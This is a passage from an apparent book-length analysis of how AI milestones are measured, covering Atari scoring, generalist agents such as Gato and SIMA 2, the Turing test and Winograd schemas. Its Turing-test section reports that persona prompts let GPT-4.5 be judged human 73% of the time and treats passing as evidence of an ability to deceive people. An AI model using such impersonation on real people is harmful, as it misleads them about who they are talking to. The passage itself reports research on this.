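The human baseline, which counts as a score of 100%, is also much harder to reach in some games than in others. In Skiing, it is close to perfect play. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists scores of −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human and −3,272 for the best possible result, so the human had covered 92% of the distance from random to perfect play. In Breakout, DeepMind's tester had covered only 3.5% of the distance from random play to the world record.

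In a few games, a program can reach "human level" without playing. DeepMind's human tester lost at Tennis, averaging −8.9, while random play averaged −23.8. Bellemare and colleagues had noticed that a program can avoid losing points in Tennis by never serving. Such a program scores zero. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, that is (0 + 23.8) / (−8.9 + 23.8), or 160%.

These differences distort any average. DQN's mean score over the 49 games was 241%, but its median was only 93.5%. Three games (Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout) supply nearly half of the mean, and without them it falls to about 136%. DQN's lowest score was 0%, in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game that forecasters later included in a question about the arrival of general AI. Its highest was 2,539%, in Video Pinball, largely because the tester scored only 6% more than random button-pressing. DQN's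 score is divided by the tester's margin over random play, so when that margin is small, any decent performance looks enormous.

By 2020 the choice of statistic could decide which program came first. Badia and colleagues compared their program, Agent57, with several others, including MuZero and an improved version of an earlier DeepMind program called R2D2:

| Statistic over 57 games | Agent57 | R2D2 (improved) | MuZero |
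|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 0.03% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 54 | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median but comes last on every other measure. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider and played Venture no better than a random program. The median exposed DQN's weakness but doesn't expose MuZero's, because more than half the games had become easy. Badia and colleagues recommend judging generality by capping each game's score at 100%, so that a very high score in one game can't make up for a failure in another. A capped mean can still obscure failures, since a program that learned nothing in two games and passed the other 55 would score 96.5%.

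### Forty-one years of skiing

The earlier programs had done badly at two kinds of game. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and a few others, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward, and until then a program that learns from rewards has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run, with five seconds added for each missed gate, and the program must work out which of its many moves lost it time.

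Agent57 deals with the first problem by rewarding itself for novelty. It adds to the game's own reward a bonus for reaching screens unlike those it has seen before:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own value of β, ranging from bold exploration to ignoring novelty altogether. Each also has its own discount, which was 0.99 in DQN. With a discount of 0.99, a program takes into account roughly the next 100 moves. Agent57 can go up to 0.9999, or about 10,000 moves, which Skiing requires. A controller chooses which of the 32 to use in each round, with a rule that is from the same family as CadiaPlayer's but counts only recent scores.

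Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game it passed was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. Badia and colleagues averaged several training runs and reported the highest point the average reached. Machado and colleagues had already objected to reporting a program's best score during training, because it biases the result upwards and hides cases where a program learns a game and then gets worse at it.

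Even so, a single method with a single group of settings had beaten the standard human score in every game, which met the milestone as defined. Badia and colleagues accepted that this score might underestimate what people can do, and described it as a standard of "reasonable performance".

### World records

They were responding to Toromanoff and colleagues, who had criticized the baseline a year earlier, so nobody can accuse these critics of raising the standard after a program had met it. Toromanoff and colleagues calculated that in the median game, the human world record is worth about 4,400% on the usual scale. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combined six improvements to it, had a median of about 200% against the usual baseline and 4.2% against the records. Their own improved version of Rainbow reached 3.1% under stricter conditions. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*,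 from 2021, lists four later programs with medians between about 25% and 51% of the record.

The records show that "superhuman" was the wrong word for most of these results, but they make a poor definition of "human level". A record is the best score anyone has ever registered, and the researchers compared it with a program's average. It can also reflect stamina, because record holders sometimes played for hours, while most researchers stopped their programs after 5 or 30 minutes. In Atlantis a good program never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit, their program went from beating no records to beating four. Many ordinary good players fall between a tester with two hours' practice and the best player in the world, and neither baseline measures them.

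### Memorised moves

An Atari 2600 has no source of randomness. Each game starts in the same state, and the same moves always lead to the same result, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves without learning to respond to the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program they called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally making a random move to look for a better sequence. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, more than twice as many as DQN in the same experiment. That is 85% of human level on DeepMind's scale, and in Asterix the Brute reached 81%. By DeepMind's 75% standard, a program that had not learned to respond to the screen would have passed both games. It did worse than DQN on the other three games in the experiment.

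Their remedy was *sticky actions*, where the console has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. This has little effect on a player who is watching the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence. The Brute's score in Space Invaders fell to 148, the same score DeepMind had recorded for random play, and its score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. DQN's scores changed much less, from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders and from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a widely used set of research tools, made sticky actions the default.

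DQN scored lower when researchers started it from positions that a human expert had reached partway through a game. Its median fell from 93.5% to 47.5%, though the time limit also changed, from 5 minutes to 30. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN still scored 1,149% in Breakout but dropped from 70% to slightly worse than random in Asterix. These results are compatible with those of the sticky-actions experiment, because DQN trained with sticky actions switched on and could get used to them, whereas the human positions were new to it when the test began. It had learned to react to the screen, but mainly to the kinds of screen that its own play produced.

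Test conditions like these can matter as much as years of research. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions and two other changes that removed hints about each game. Its median score relative to the world records fell by 1.6 percentage points, compared with a gain of about 1.8 points from DQN to Rainbow.

### Two hours of practice

DeepMind's tester had about two hours, or 432,000 frames, to learn each game. DQN had 200 million frames, and Agent57 needed 78 billion for Skiing, roughly 180,000 times as many as the tester. The Atari 100k test removes most of this advantage by limiting the program to 100,000 actions, which at four frames per action is a little under two hours of play.

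Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, consider this valuable but warn that such a tight budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games where rewards are easy to find. They instead kept all 57 games and the full human baseline, and reduced the play needed to reach it. Their program, MEME, passed the human baseline in every game within 390 million frames. This is about 75 days of play rather than 41 years, but still about 900 times as long as the tester practised.

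Equal hours would not make the contest equal either, because a person new to an Atari game already knows that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous, while the program has to learn both. Whether practice time should count depends on what the test is for. A cheat on the games site can use any program that plays well now, even one that needed 41 years of simulated play to get there. But if the managers are worried about newly invented games, they need to measure how long a program takes to learn one.

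Bellemare and colleagues suggested that once programs mastered Atari, researchers should move on to the Commodore 64, then to the Nintendo, and so on towards modern consoles. The 57 games reached *saturation* in the early 2020s as a test of final performance against the usual baseline, meaning that the best programs all passed and the test could no longer distinguish between them. A program that beat the baseline on every game in 2026 would only repeat a six-year-old result unless it also learned faster, coped with stricter conditions or came closer to the records.

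### Writing the humans into the pass mark

The managers of the games site wrote "as well as a club player", which at least names a kind of person. Club players are also the right baseline, because they are the people a cheat would be trying to beat. If the managers had written "better than the best human", cheats would have been winning prizes for years before the alarm went off. A baseline of beginners would have set it off for programs too weak to be useful to a cheat.

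They would then need enough players to see how much club players differ. DeepMind used only one tester, so readers cannot tell whether 31.8 is a typical score at Breakout or an unlucky one. With thirty players, the managers could set the mark at the median player's score and report what share of the group a program beats. The rule should state how many hours each player may practise and how much time is allowed per game. It should also include a prize, because Bellemare and colleagues observed that people often play without trying to maximise their score. The same conditions have to be fixed for the program, including how long it may train on the new games and whether its average or best result counts.

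The managers must also decide how to combine results from the twenty games, and the Atari researchers' best practice of requiring success in every game could mislead them. That standard is good for testing a claim that a program is general, because one failure refutes the claim, but it is far too lenient as a trigger for safeguards. A program that beats club players in nineteen of the twenty games would not trigger them, though cheats could use it in all nineteen. MuZero, which reached human level in 51 of 57 Atari games, would not have triggered them either. The managers should instead count the games in which a program reaches the mark and act when there are enough of them to do harm, which might be three.

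## One system for many tasks: multi-game and multi-task agents

Agent57 scored above the human baseline in all 57 Atari games, but it used a separately trained network for each game, so the generality was in the method. People also call a system general when one trained network can do many tasks (*breadth*) or can learn tasks that its training left out (*learning new tasks*).

Researchers hope that breadth will enable systems to learn new tasks through *transfer*, in which training on some tasks makes a system better at others. Skill at the piano helps someone learn the organ, but not swimming. Between 2021 and 2025, DeepMind built several systems that show how widely breadth and the ability to learn new tasks can diverge.

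### Turning everything into tokens

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions photographs, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Generalist Agent* that Gato uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every task, whereas most earlier systems shared only a design across tasks.

Gato works like a language model, a program that learns to predict how a text continues. Language models treat text as a sequence of *tokens*, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. Gato's developers turned everything else into tokens too:

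- A piece of text becomes one of 32,000 numbers, starting from 0.
- An image becomes a row of small squares, 16 pixels on a side, and each square takes one place in the sequence.
- A button press becomes a whole number below 1,024.
- The force on a robot's joint becomes a value between −1 and 1, which falls into one of 1,024 equal steps numbered from 32,000 upwards. A value of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

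A game of Breakout is then a long sequence of tokens for a screen, a separator, the button pressed, the next screen and so on. The same number can represent part of a word or a button press, and Gato has to infer which from context.

Gato learned by imitation and never played for points during training. For nearly all the games and robot tasks, its developers first trained specialist programs by trial and error and recorded them at work. They found that it helped to keep only recordings that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Gato then learned to predict the next token in these recordings, and in large collections of text and captioned images, by minimising

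loss = −Σ m · log p(token | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that Gato gave to the token that actually came next. The factor m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato learned what the specialist would do but not what the screen would show next. If it gave the specialist's actual move a probability of one half, the penalty was 0.69, and if it gave 1%, the penalty was 4.6.

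To use Gato on a task, the developers first give it part of a successful demonstration to identify the task. Gato then receives the current screen or sensor readings, produces an action one token at a time, and receives the result. It can attend to only 1,024 tokens at once, which covers about ten moments of play at most when a single image takes up more than a hundred tokens.

### What 450 out of 604 means

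In the headline result, Gato scored more than halfway from random play to the expert's score on over 450 of 604 tasks. If random play earns 100 points and the expert 900, for example, Gato needs more than 500. This is the scale from the Atari tests, with a specialist program in place of the human. Gato had learned by imitating these specialist programs, so the result measures how much of their skill it retained, but not how good they were.

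The 604 tasks are also less varied than a reader might assume from the total. They consist of 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and eight collections of text or captioned images. Of the control tasks, 254 are levels of DM Lab, a 3D environment for testing navigation, and the expert on all of them was one program that had trained on only 18 tasks. Another 110 come from four versions of one suite of physics simulations. Together, these two groups make up 60% of the list. A vast collection of web pages, books, news articles and code counts as one task, as does the puzzle game Sokoban.

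Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games it had trained on. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it reached that level in 44 games. Learning hundreds of other tasks had apparently made Gato a good deal worse at Atari, though the researchers expected a larger network to do better. They also acknowledged that Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong.

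### "The Game is Over!"

Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the Gato team, wrote on Twitter that AI was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!" He used "scale" broadly. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". Gato's results gave his view some support, because its developers had trained networks of three sizes and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. Gato had to run fast enough to control a robot, so it had only 1.2 billion weights, compared with 540 billion in a Google language model of the same year.

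The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called de Freitas's view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and argued that success on a few problems does not guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest. He wrote that systems like Gato still made bizarre errors of a kind that critics of neural networks had pointed out in 1988. He quoted Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind scientist who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation. But Shanahan also wrote, "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe." The Next Web (2022) compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than a single game you can play in 600 ways.

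The best evidence on this point comes from Gato's developers, who kept four tasks out of its training to test whether training on other tasks helped Gato learn them. They had hoped to teach Gato a new task by showing it a demonstration, but its memory was too short, and early trials on new environments found no significant benefit. So they retrained a smaller version on a limited number of demonstrations of each of the four tasks, and compared it with versions whose earlier training covered only related tasks, only text and images, or nothing.

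The version trained on everything did best at balancing a pole on a cart, ahead of the version trained only on related tasks. It also led in a simulated assembly task, but by less. In a DM Lab level about collecting apples, training on related tasks alone was enough. In Atari boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed to do best.

Transfer between closely related tasks could be strong. The robot had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After retraining on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on the demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

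The critics were right that Gato had shown little transfer between distant tasks. De Freitas was predicting what larger systems would do, which results from a small system could not refute. But when his team charted improvement with size across all the domains, they measured it on tasks Gato had trained on. Marcus conceded later in 2022 that bigger models had kept doing more impressive things, but maintained that this would not lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence).

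### XLand and AdA

DeepMind had already tried to address new tasks more directly. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player, and other players who may help or compete. A goal joins simple conditions with "and" and "or", for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The agent receives a first-person view and its own goal.

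The researchers write that general capability is "not strictly defined". They preferred broad ability to narrow skill, and wanted an agent that fails completely at as few tasks as possible and is competent at as many as possible. They therefore divide the agent's score on each task by an estimate of the best obtainable score, then take every percentile of the results from 0 to 50. One agent ranks above another only if it does at least as well at all these percentiles and better at one or more. An agent with full marks on 49% of tasks and nothing on the rest averages 49%, but scores zero at every percentile measured.

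The test had 11,746 tasks. When choosing the tasks that would steer training, Stooke and colleagues left out any game or world too similar to one in the test. The same precaution would have helped the organisers of GVGAI. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, and no human could have solved the ones it failed. Earning some reward is easy, since the agent only has to meet the goal for one of a task's 900 time steps, but its median score was also high, at 112% of the estimated best. That estimate came from other agents, not from people.

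This agent was always given its goal, and the laws of its world never changed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) made the problem harder by adding rules that the agent may have to discover. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come near each other, and a different object appear. The team's agent, AdA, gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can experiment early on and use what it finds later, without any change to its weights.

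AdA's score rose with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag. Gato lacked this kind of learning. But the same software had generated both the 1,000 held-out tasks and AdA's training tasks, which came from a pool of 25 billion. Humans solved one hand-written task that AdA could not, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This almost never happens in XLand. AdA could learn new tasks within one family, but it had none of Gato's breadth outside that family.

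### SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind's next agents played commercial video games. SIMA, from 2024, looked at the screen and used a keyboard and mouse to carry out short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". Its successor, SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that DeepMind trained further on recordings of people playing and then by trial and error. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the new agent roughly doubled SIMA's success rate in its ten training environments and came close to experienced players' rate.

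The team then tested SIMA 2 in two games that they had not trained it on, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for the first SIMA. Minecraft was new to SIMA 2 only in a limited sense, because Gemini's training data included a great deal about it. The team chose Minecraft partly to find out whether that knowledge would help, and chose ASKA because it was recent.

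People who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft on their first attempts, and the team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching this level. The team found that after two or three tasks a person has learned the controls and the layout and is no longer a beginner, so people surpass the standard of "as good as a person new to the game" within minutes. The players tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 failed because it explored badly. The team warns against reading too much into the comparison.

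SIMA 2 can also improve through practice. In the game ASKA, one copy of Gemini set it tasks, another scored videos of its attempts, and it trained on the results. It went from succeeding at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to succeeding at all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced players, as judged by Gemini. Unlike AdA, it learned by changing its weights, so the final results describe a different system from the one that started the test.

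### Language models in the Game Arena

By this time most researchers had stopped training such agents from scratch and were adapting existing models instead. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) attributes this change to the cost of training, though it still ranks Gato first for the variety of its decision-making tasks. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one of the newer agents, a language model that its developers adapted to robot control, video games and computer interfaces.

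Language models had overtaken Gato in breadth, but their knowledge of games did not enable them to play well. The SIMA Team tested two ordinary Gemini models on its training games, and they succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks, despite the team's considerable effort to find the right instructions. The extra training that fixed this also lowered SIMA 2's scores by 8% in programming, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science, relative to the model it came from.

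Games in which players type their moves suit language models better. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, launched Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the ratings that followed were based on at least 40 matches between each pair of models, which played without tools or move-checking software. In February 2026 Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden identities and persuasion. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess and Werewolf rankings.

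Like the Stanford contest, these tables rank programs against each other and set no pass mark. *ChessArena* (2026) used a fixed opponent, Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. None of 13 language models beat it, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Newer models may well do better. A high place in the Game Arena would be evidence of breadth but not of learning new tasks, because much has already been written about chess, poker and Werewolf.

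### Six hundred programs on a drive

Someone could combine 600 specialist programs, including the experts that Gato imitated, with a script that recognises each task and runs the right program. This collection would score about 100% on Gato's control tasks, because the experts' scores define 100%. If breadth means doing well on a list of known tasks, the collection would be more general than Gato.

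A definition could exclude the drive by requiring a single network, but that would restrict how the system is built, not what it can do. A 601st task would be a better test, because the drive has no program for it, while AdA could learn it within a few attempts if it belonged to XLand. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes this ability in its definition of a generalist agent, which should acquire reusable knowledge and adapt it instead of learning a separate model for every task. The drive clearly fails this definition. Gato is a doubtful case, because engineers had to retrain it for each new task, and they could equally retrain the closest program on the drive. Gato's developers came close to testing whether its breadth gave it an advantage over such a program when they compared it with networks that knew only related tasks. The additional breadth helped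 clearly on one task, slightly on another and not at all on two.

For the managers of the games site, the drive is as much of a problem as a general intelligence as long as people play only the 600 games on it. If somebody invents a new game, the drive won't help anyone cheat at it. Whether the drive should trigger a threshold therefore depends on what the threshold is meant to detect, and a company worried about a short list of dangerous tasks should treat a collection of specialist systems as seriously as a single versatile model.

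### "Across a wide range of tasks"

A threshold for AI that performs well "across a wide range of tasks" would leave most of this open. Gato alone gives four different answers:

| What the phrase might require | Gato's result |
|---|---|
| Half the expert's score on tasks it trained on | More than 450 of 604 |
| The average human score on Atari games it trained on | 23 of 51 |
| Better learning of new tasks, after retraining, thanks to unrelated ones | 2 of 4, one of them by a small margin |
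| Learning new tasks from a demonstration, without retraining | No significant benefit in early trials |

The top row also depends on how one counts tasks. If DM Lab's 254 levels counted as one task, as Sokoban does, the total would fall from 604 to 351, and Gato's share could change considerably even if the model stayed the same.

The managers avoided some of this by writing "any board game from its rules", which specifies the kind of task and allows for new games. Besides limiting practice time, they need to specify who may adapt the program to each game. If its developers can retrain it on each new game, the test measures their method, as it did with Agent57. A test in which nobody may change the program after the rules are released measures whether the program itself can learn.

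## Inferring an ability from a test: the Turing test, Winograd schemas and bundled tests

Even a fair test demonstrates an ability only by inference. If a program beat club players at twenty newly invented games, the managers of the games site would conclude that it could play almost any board game. Their reasoning would have this form:

- Only a system with ability A could pass test T.
- System S passes T.
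- Therefore S has A.

The logic is valid, so if the conclusion is false, one of the first two lines must be false. Disputes like those over the Atari games are mostly about whether S really passed. The word "only" is harder to defend, because it covers every way of passing, including methods nobody had invented when researchers designed the test.

In practice "only" can tolerate some exceptions. What matters is how much likelier a pass is for a system that has the ability than for one that lacks it:

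odds of A after a pass = odds of A before × P(pass | A) / P(pass | no A)

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having the ability, or odds of 1 to 9. If systems with the ability pass 95% of the time and systems without it pass 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the probability to 68%. If developers then find a shortcut that lets systems without the ability pass half the time, a pass becomes much weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by only 1.9 and raising the probability to 17%.

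The shortcut has weakened the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is named for. A construct is a quality that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or common sense. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, and policies based on it may lack sound evidence. The problem is worst for tests of general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible AI when their validity as broad measures of progress is doubtful.

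### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether machines could be intelligent. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses at the same time, one human and one machine, and each tries to persuade the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. As Jones and Bergen explain in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Turing argued that people would then have no grounds for calling the human intelligent but not the machine. He expected the test to be broad because the interrogator could ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He suggested five minutes of conversation but did not say who the interrogators should be or what they should gain by being right.

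The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, was the best-known attempt to run such a test. Each year it gave a bronze medal to the program the judges found most humanlike, so it always had a winner, like the Stanford games contest. The organisers reserved a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and nobody ever won it. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from 2023, the last contest took place in 2019 and did not use judges.

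In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after a third of the judges at its event took it for a human. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers took their 30% pass mark from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. But Turing was forecasting progress, and he did not say that a machine that fooled 30% of people would be intelligent. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, call Goostman "clearly non-intelligent" and cite it as a reason for wanting a better test.

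### GPT-4.5 as a shy teenager

In a public online Turing test, Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games. They judged real humans to be human only 66% of the time, so GPT-4's result is weaker evidence of a pass than it looks.

Their 2025 study used Turing's arrangement of one interrogator and two witnesses. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the median conversation was eight messages long. The researchers tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with and without instructions to adopt a persona. The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, never ended a sentence with a full stop and usually replied in fewer than five words. For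 comparison, they also tested GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick it 50% of the time.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
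| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not all guessing. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times in four, which is more than the test requires. The table also shows how lenient the Reading pass mark of 30% was. Both language models would have met it without a persona, and ELIZA would have come close among the Prolific participants.

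Passing depended on more than intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing its knowledge or its ability to reason. The interrogators seldom looked for intelligence in Turing's sense. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. One of the most reliable reasons they gave for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. Some judged ELIZA human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is only part of this.

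They nevertheless argue that although a machine might fail for superficial reasons, it cannot win by tricks alone when it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. This is not quite convincing, because if interrogators mostly go by typing style, a machine could win by imitating that style well. A better defence is that the model had to keep up the imitation with strangers who could say anything they liked, which ELIZA could not have done whatever instructions it received. The test also has no fixed list of questions to memorise, and interrogators can get better at it. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine, although the 2025 study found no consistent effect of either.

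The strongest case for the Turing test is as a test of the ability to deceive people, rather than of intelligence. If a government is worried about machines that impersonate people to defraud them, a system that passes has already done much of what the government fears, at least for five minutes. Passing is therefore fairly direct evidence that a system can deceive, whether it does so by intelligence or by tricks such as leaving out full stops.

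Reactions to the 2025 result did not settle whether the milestone had been reached. A trader on *AGI When?*, a prediction market whose rules require conversations of at least two hours, objected that five minutes was too short but still called the result strong evidence that AI would soon pass the full test. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on a forecasting site, remained open, and in October 2025 the forecasters' estimate was May 2029. The question was written almost three years before the GPT-4.5 result, so its stricter conditions were not a response to it. By September 2026 interest in the test had faded. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs the main conference on artificial general intelligence, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests. For Turing's imitation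 game, it listed only evidence from earlier GPT models.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test that would be easier to mark and harder to fake. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, like this one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
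- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The program receives one of the two sentences, chosen at random, and must determine whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People answer almost without thinking, by using what they know about objects and containers. Grammar doesn't help, because both sentences have the same structure. A rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" doesn't help either, because it gets exactly one sentence in each pair right and so scores 50%.

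The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words tend to occur together. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks this rule because "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text. Levesque and his colleagues thought that, without such clues, a program could get close to 100% only with common sense.

The Winograd schema test looked very hard for several years. Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016. The organisers used sixty pronoun problems as a qualifying round for the schemas, because these were easier to collect, mostly from published writing. The best program scored 58%. Most of the others had been given only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Progress then came quickly. In May 2019 a system by Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard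 set of 273 sentences, and that November another system reached 90.1%. People score about 95%.

Both systems were built on language models trained on large amounts of text and then on pronoun problems. One way to use such a model is to replace "it" with each noun and compare the model's probabilities for the two results. If "the trophy is too large" is more probable in that context than "the suitcase is too large", the program answers "the trophy". It can do this without working out what would happen if somebody tried to close the suitcase.

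### Shortcuts and leaked questions

Doubts about the success fall into two groups. The systems may have passed because the test was flawed, or they may have passed a sound test without having common sense.

Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple word association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" points to the roof, because people repair roofs far more often than trees. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would average only about 57%, so this flaw explains little of the 90%. The marking was also generous, because systems got credit for each sentence separately. If credit required solving both sentences of a pair, a program that guessed would drop from 50% to 25%, and one that always chose the nearest noun would drop to zero. A system that got 90% of single sentences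 right might have solved as few as 80% of the pairs.

Another possible flaw is *contamination*, the presence of test material in a system's training data. It is a growing problem for every published test because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages. The Winograd schemas, for example, had been on the web since about 2011. A system trained on test material may repeat a stored answer, so we can't infer the ability from a correct answer. Material that closely resembles the test can cause the same problem. One set of pronoun problems that researchers used for training contained six items very similar to ones in the standard test. The GVGAI organisers had already seen this problem when a program did well only on a secret level that resembled a practice level.

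Copied questions cannot explain the whole result either. In June 2019 a system scored 89% on a version of the challenge whose test items came from an unpublished collection, so it had evidently learned something about pronouns that carried over to new sentences. Kocijan and colleagues also describe experiments by Elazar and others, who tightened the marking, the training and the form of the task together and found that scores fell significantly. Elazar's group attributed the earlier high scores to lax evaluation, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge and reasoning that had leaked from the models' training data. The third complaint is more debatable, because a model trained on a thousand descriptions of things not fitting into boxes has learned about boxes from other people, as children partly do.

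A mistake in the challenge's design persuaded Kocijan and colleagues that it had failed. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to use it too. Earlier researchers had made the same mistake about chess. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce brute-force methods "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The sentences also covered only a small part of common sense. Only one involved reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and none dealt with ethical choices.

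This is unusually good testimony, since Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped to create the challenge and Kocijan built the first system to do well at it. The researchers had also changed their emphasis quickly, reinterpreting the milestone within about three years of its being met in 2019. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers, still introduced the schemas as "in principle requiring a deep understanding" of a text.

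A defender of the challenge could say that it did the first half of its job, which was to expose programs that lacked common sense. It did so reliably for most of a decade, and a hundred sentences were enough to distinguish a program that scored 50% from a person who scored 95%. The defender could add that it also picked out the right kind of system. The language models that passed in 2019 were early members of a family that has since become far more capable. Elazar's criticism was directed at models specially trained on pronoun problems, and later models do not need that training. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might have a system carry out a new task from verbal instructions, which language models now do routinely. AGI Society lists a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer.

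That defence is persuasive as history, but it does not justify inferring the ability from the score. In 2019 nobody could have known from the 90% alone that the method would lead to much broader ability. The systems that scored 90% did not have that ability, and a threshold has to classify the system being tested correctly.

### Four tests in one question

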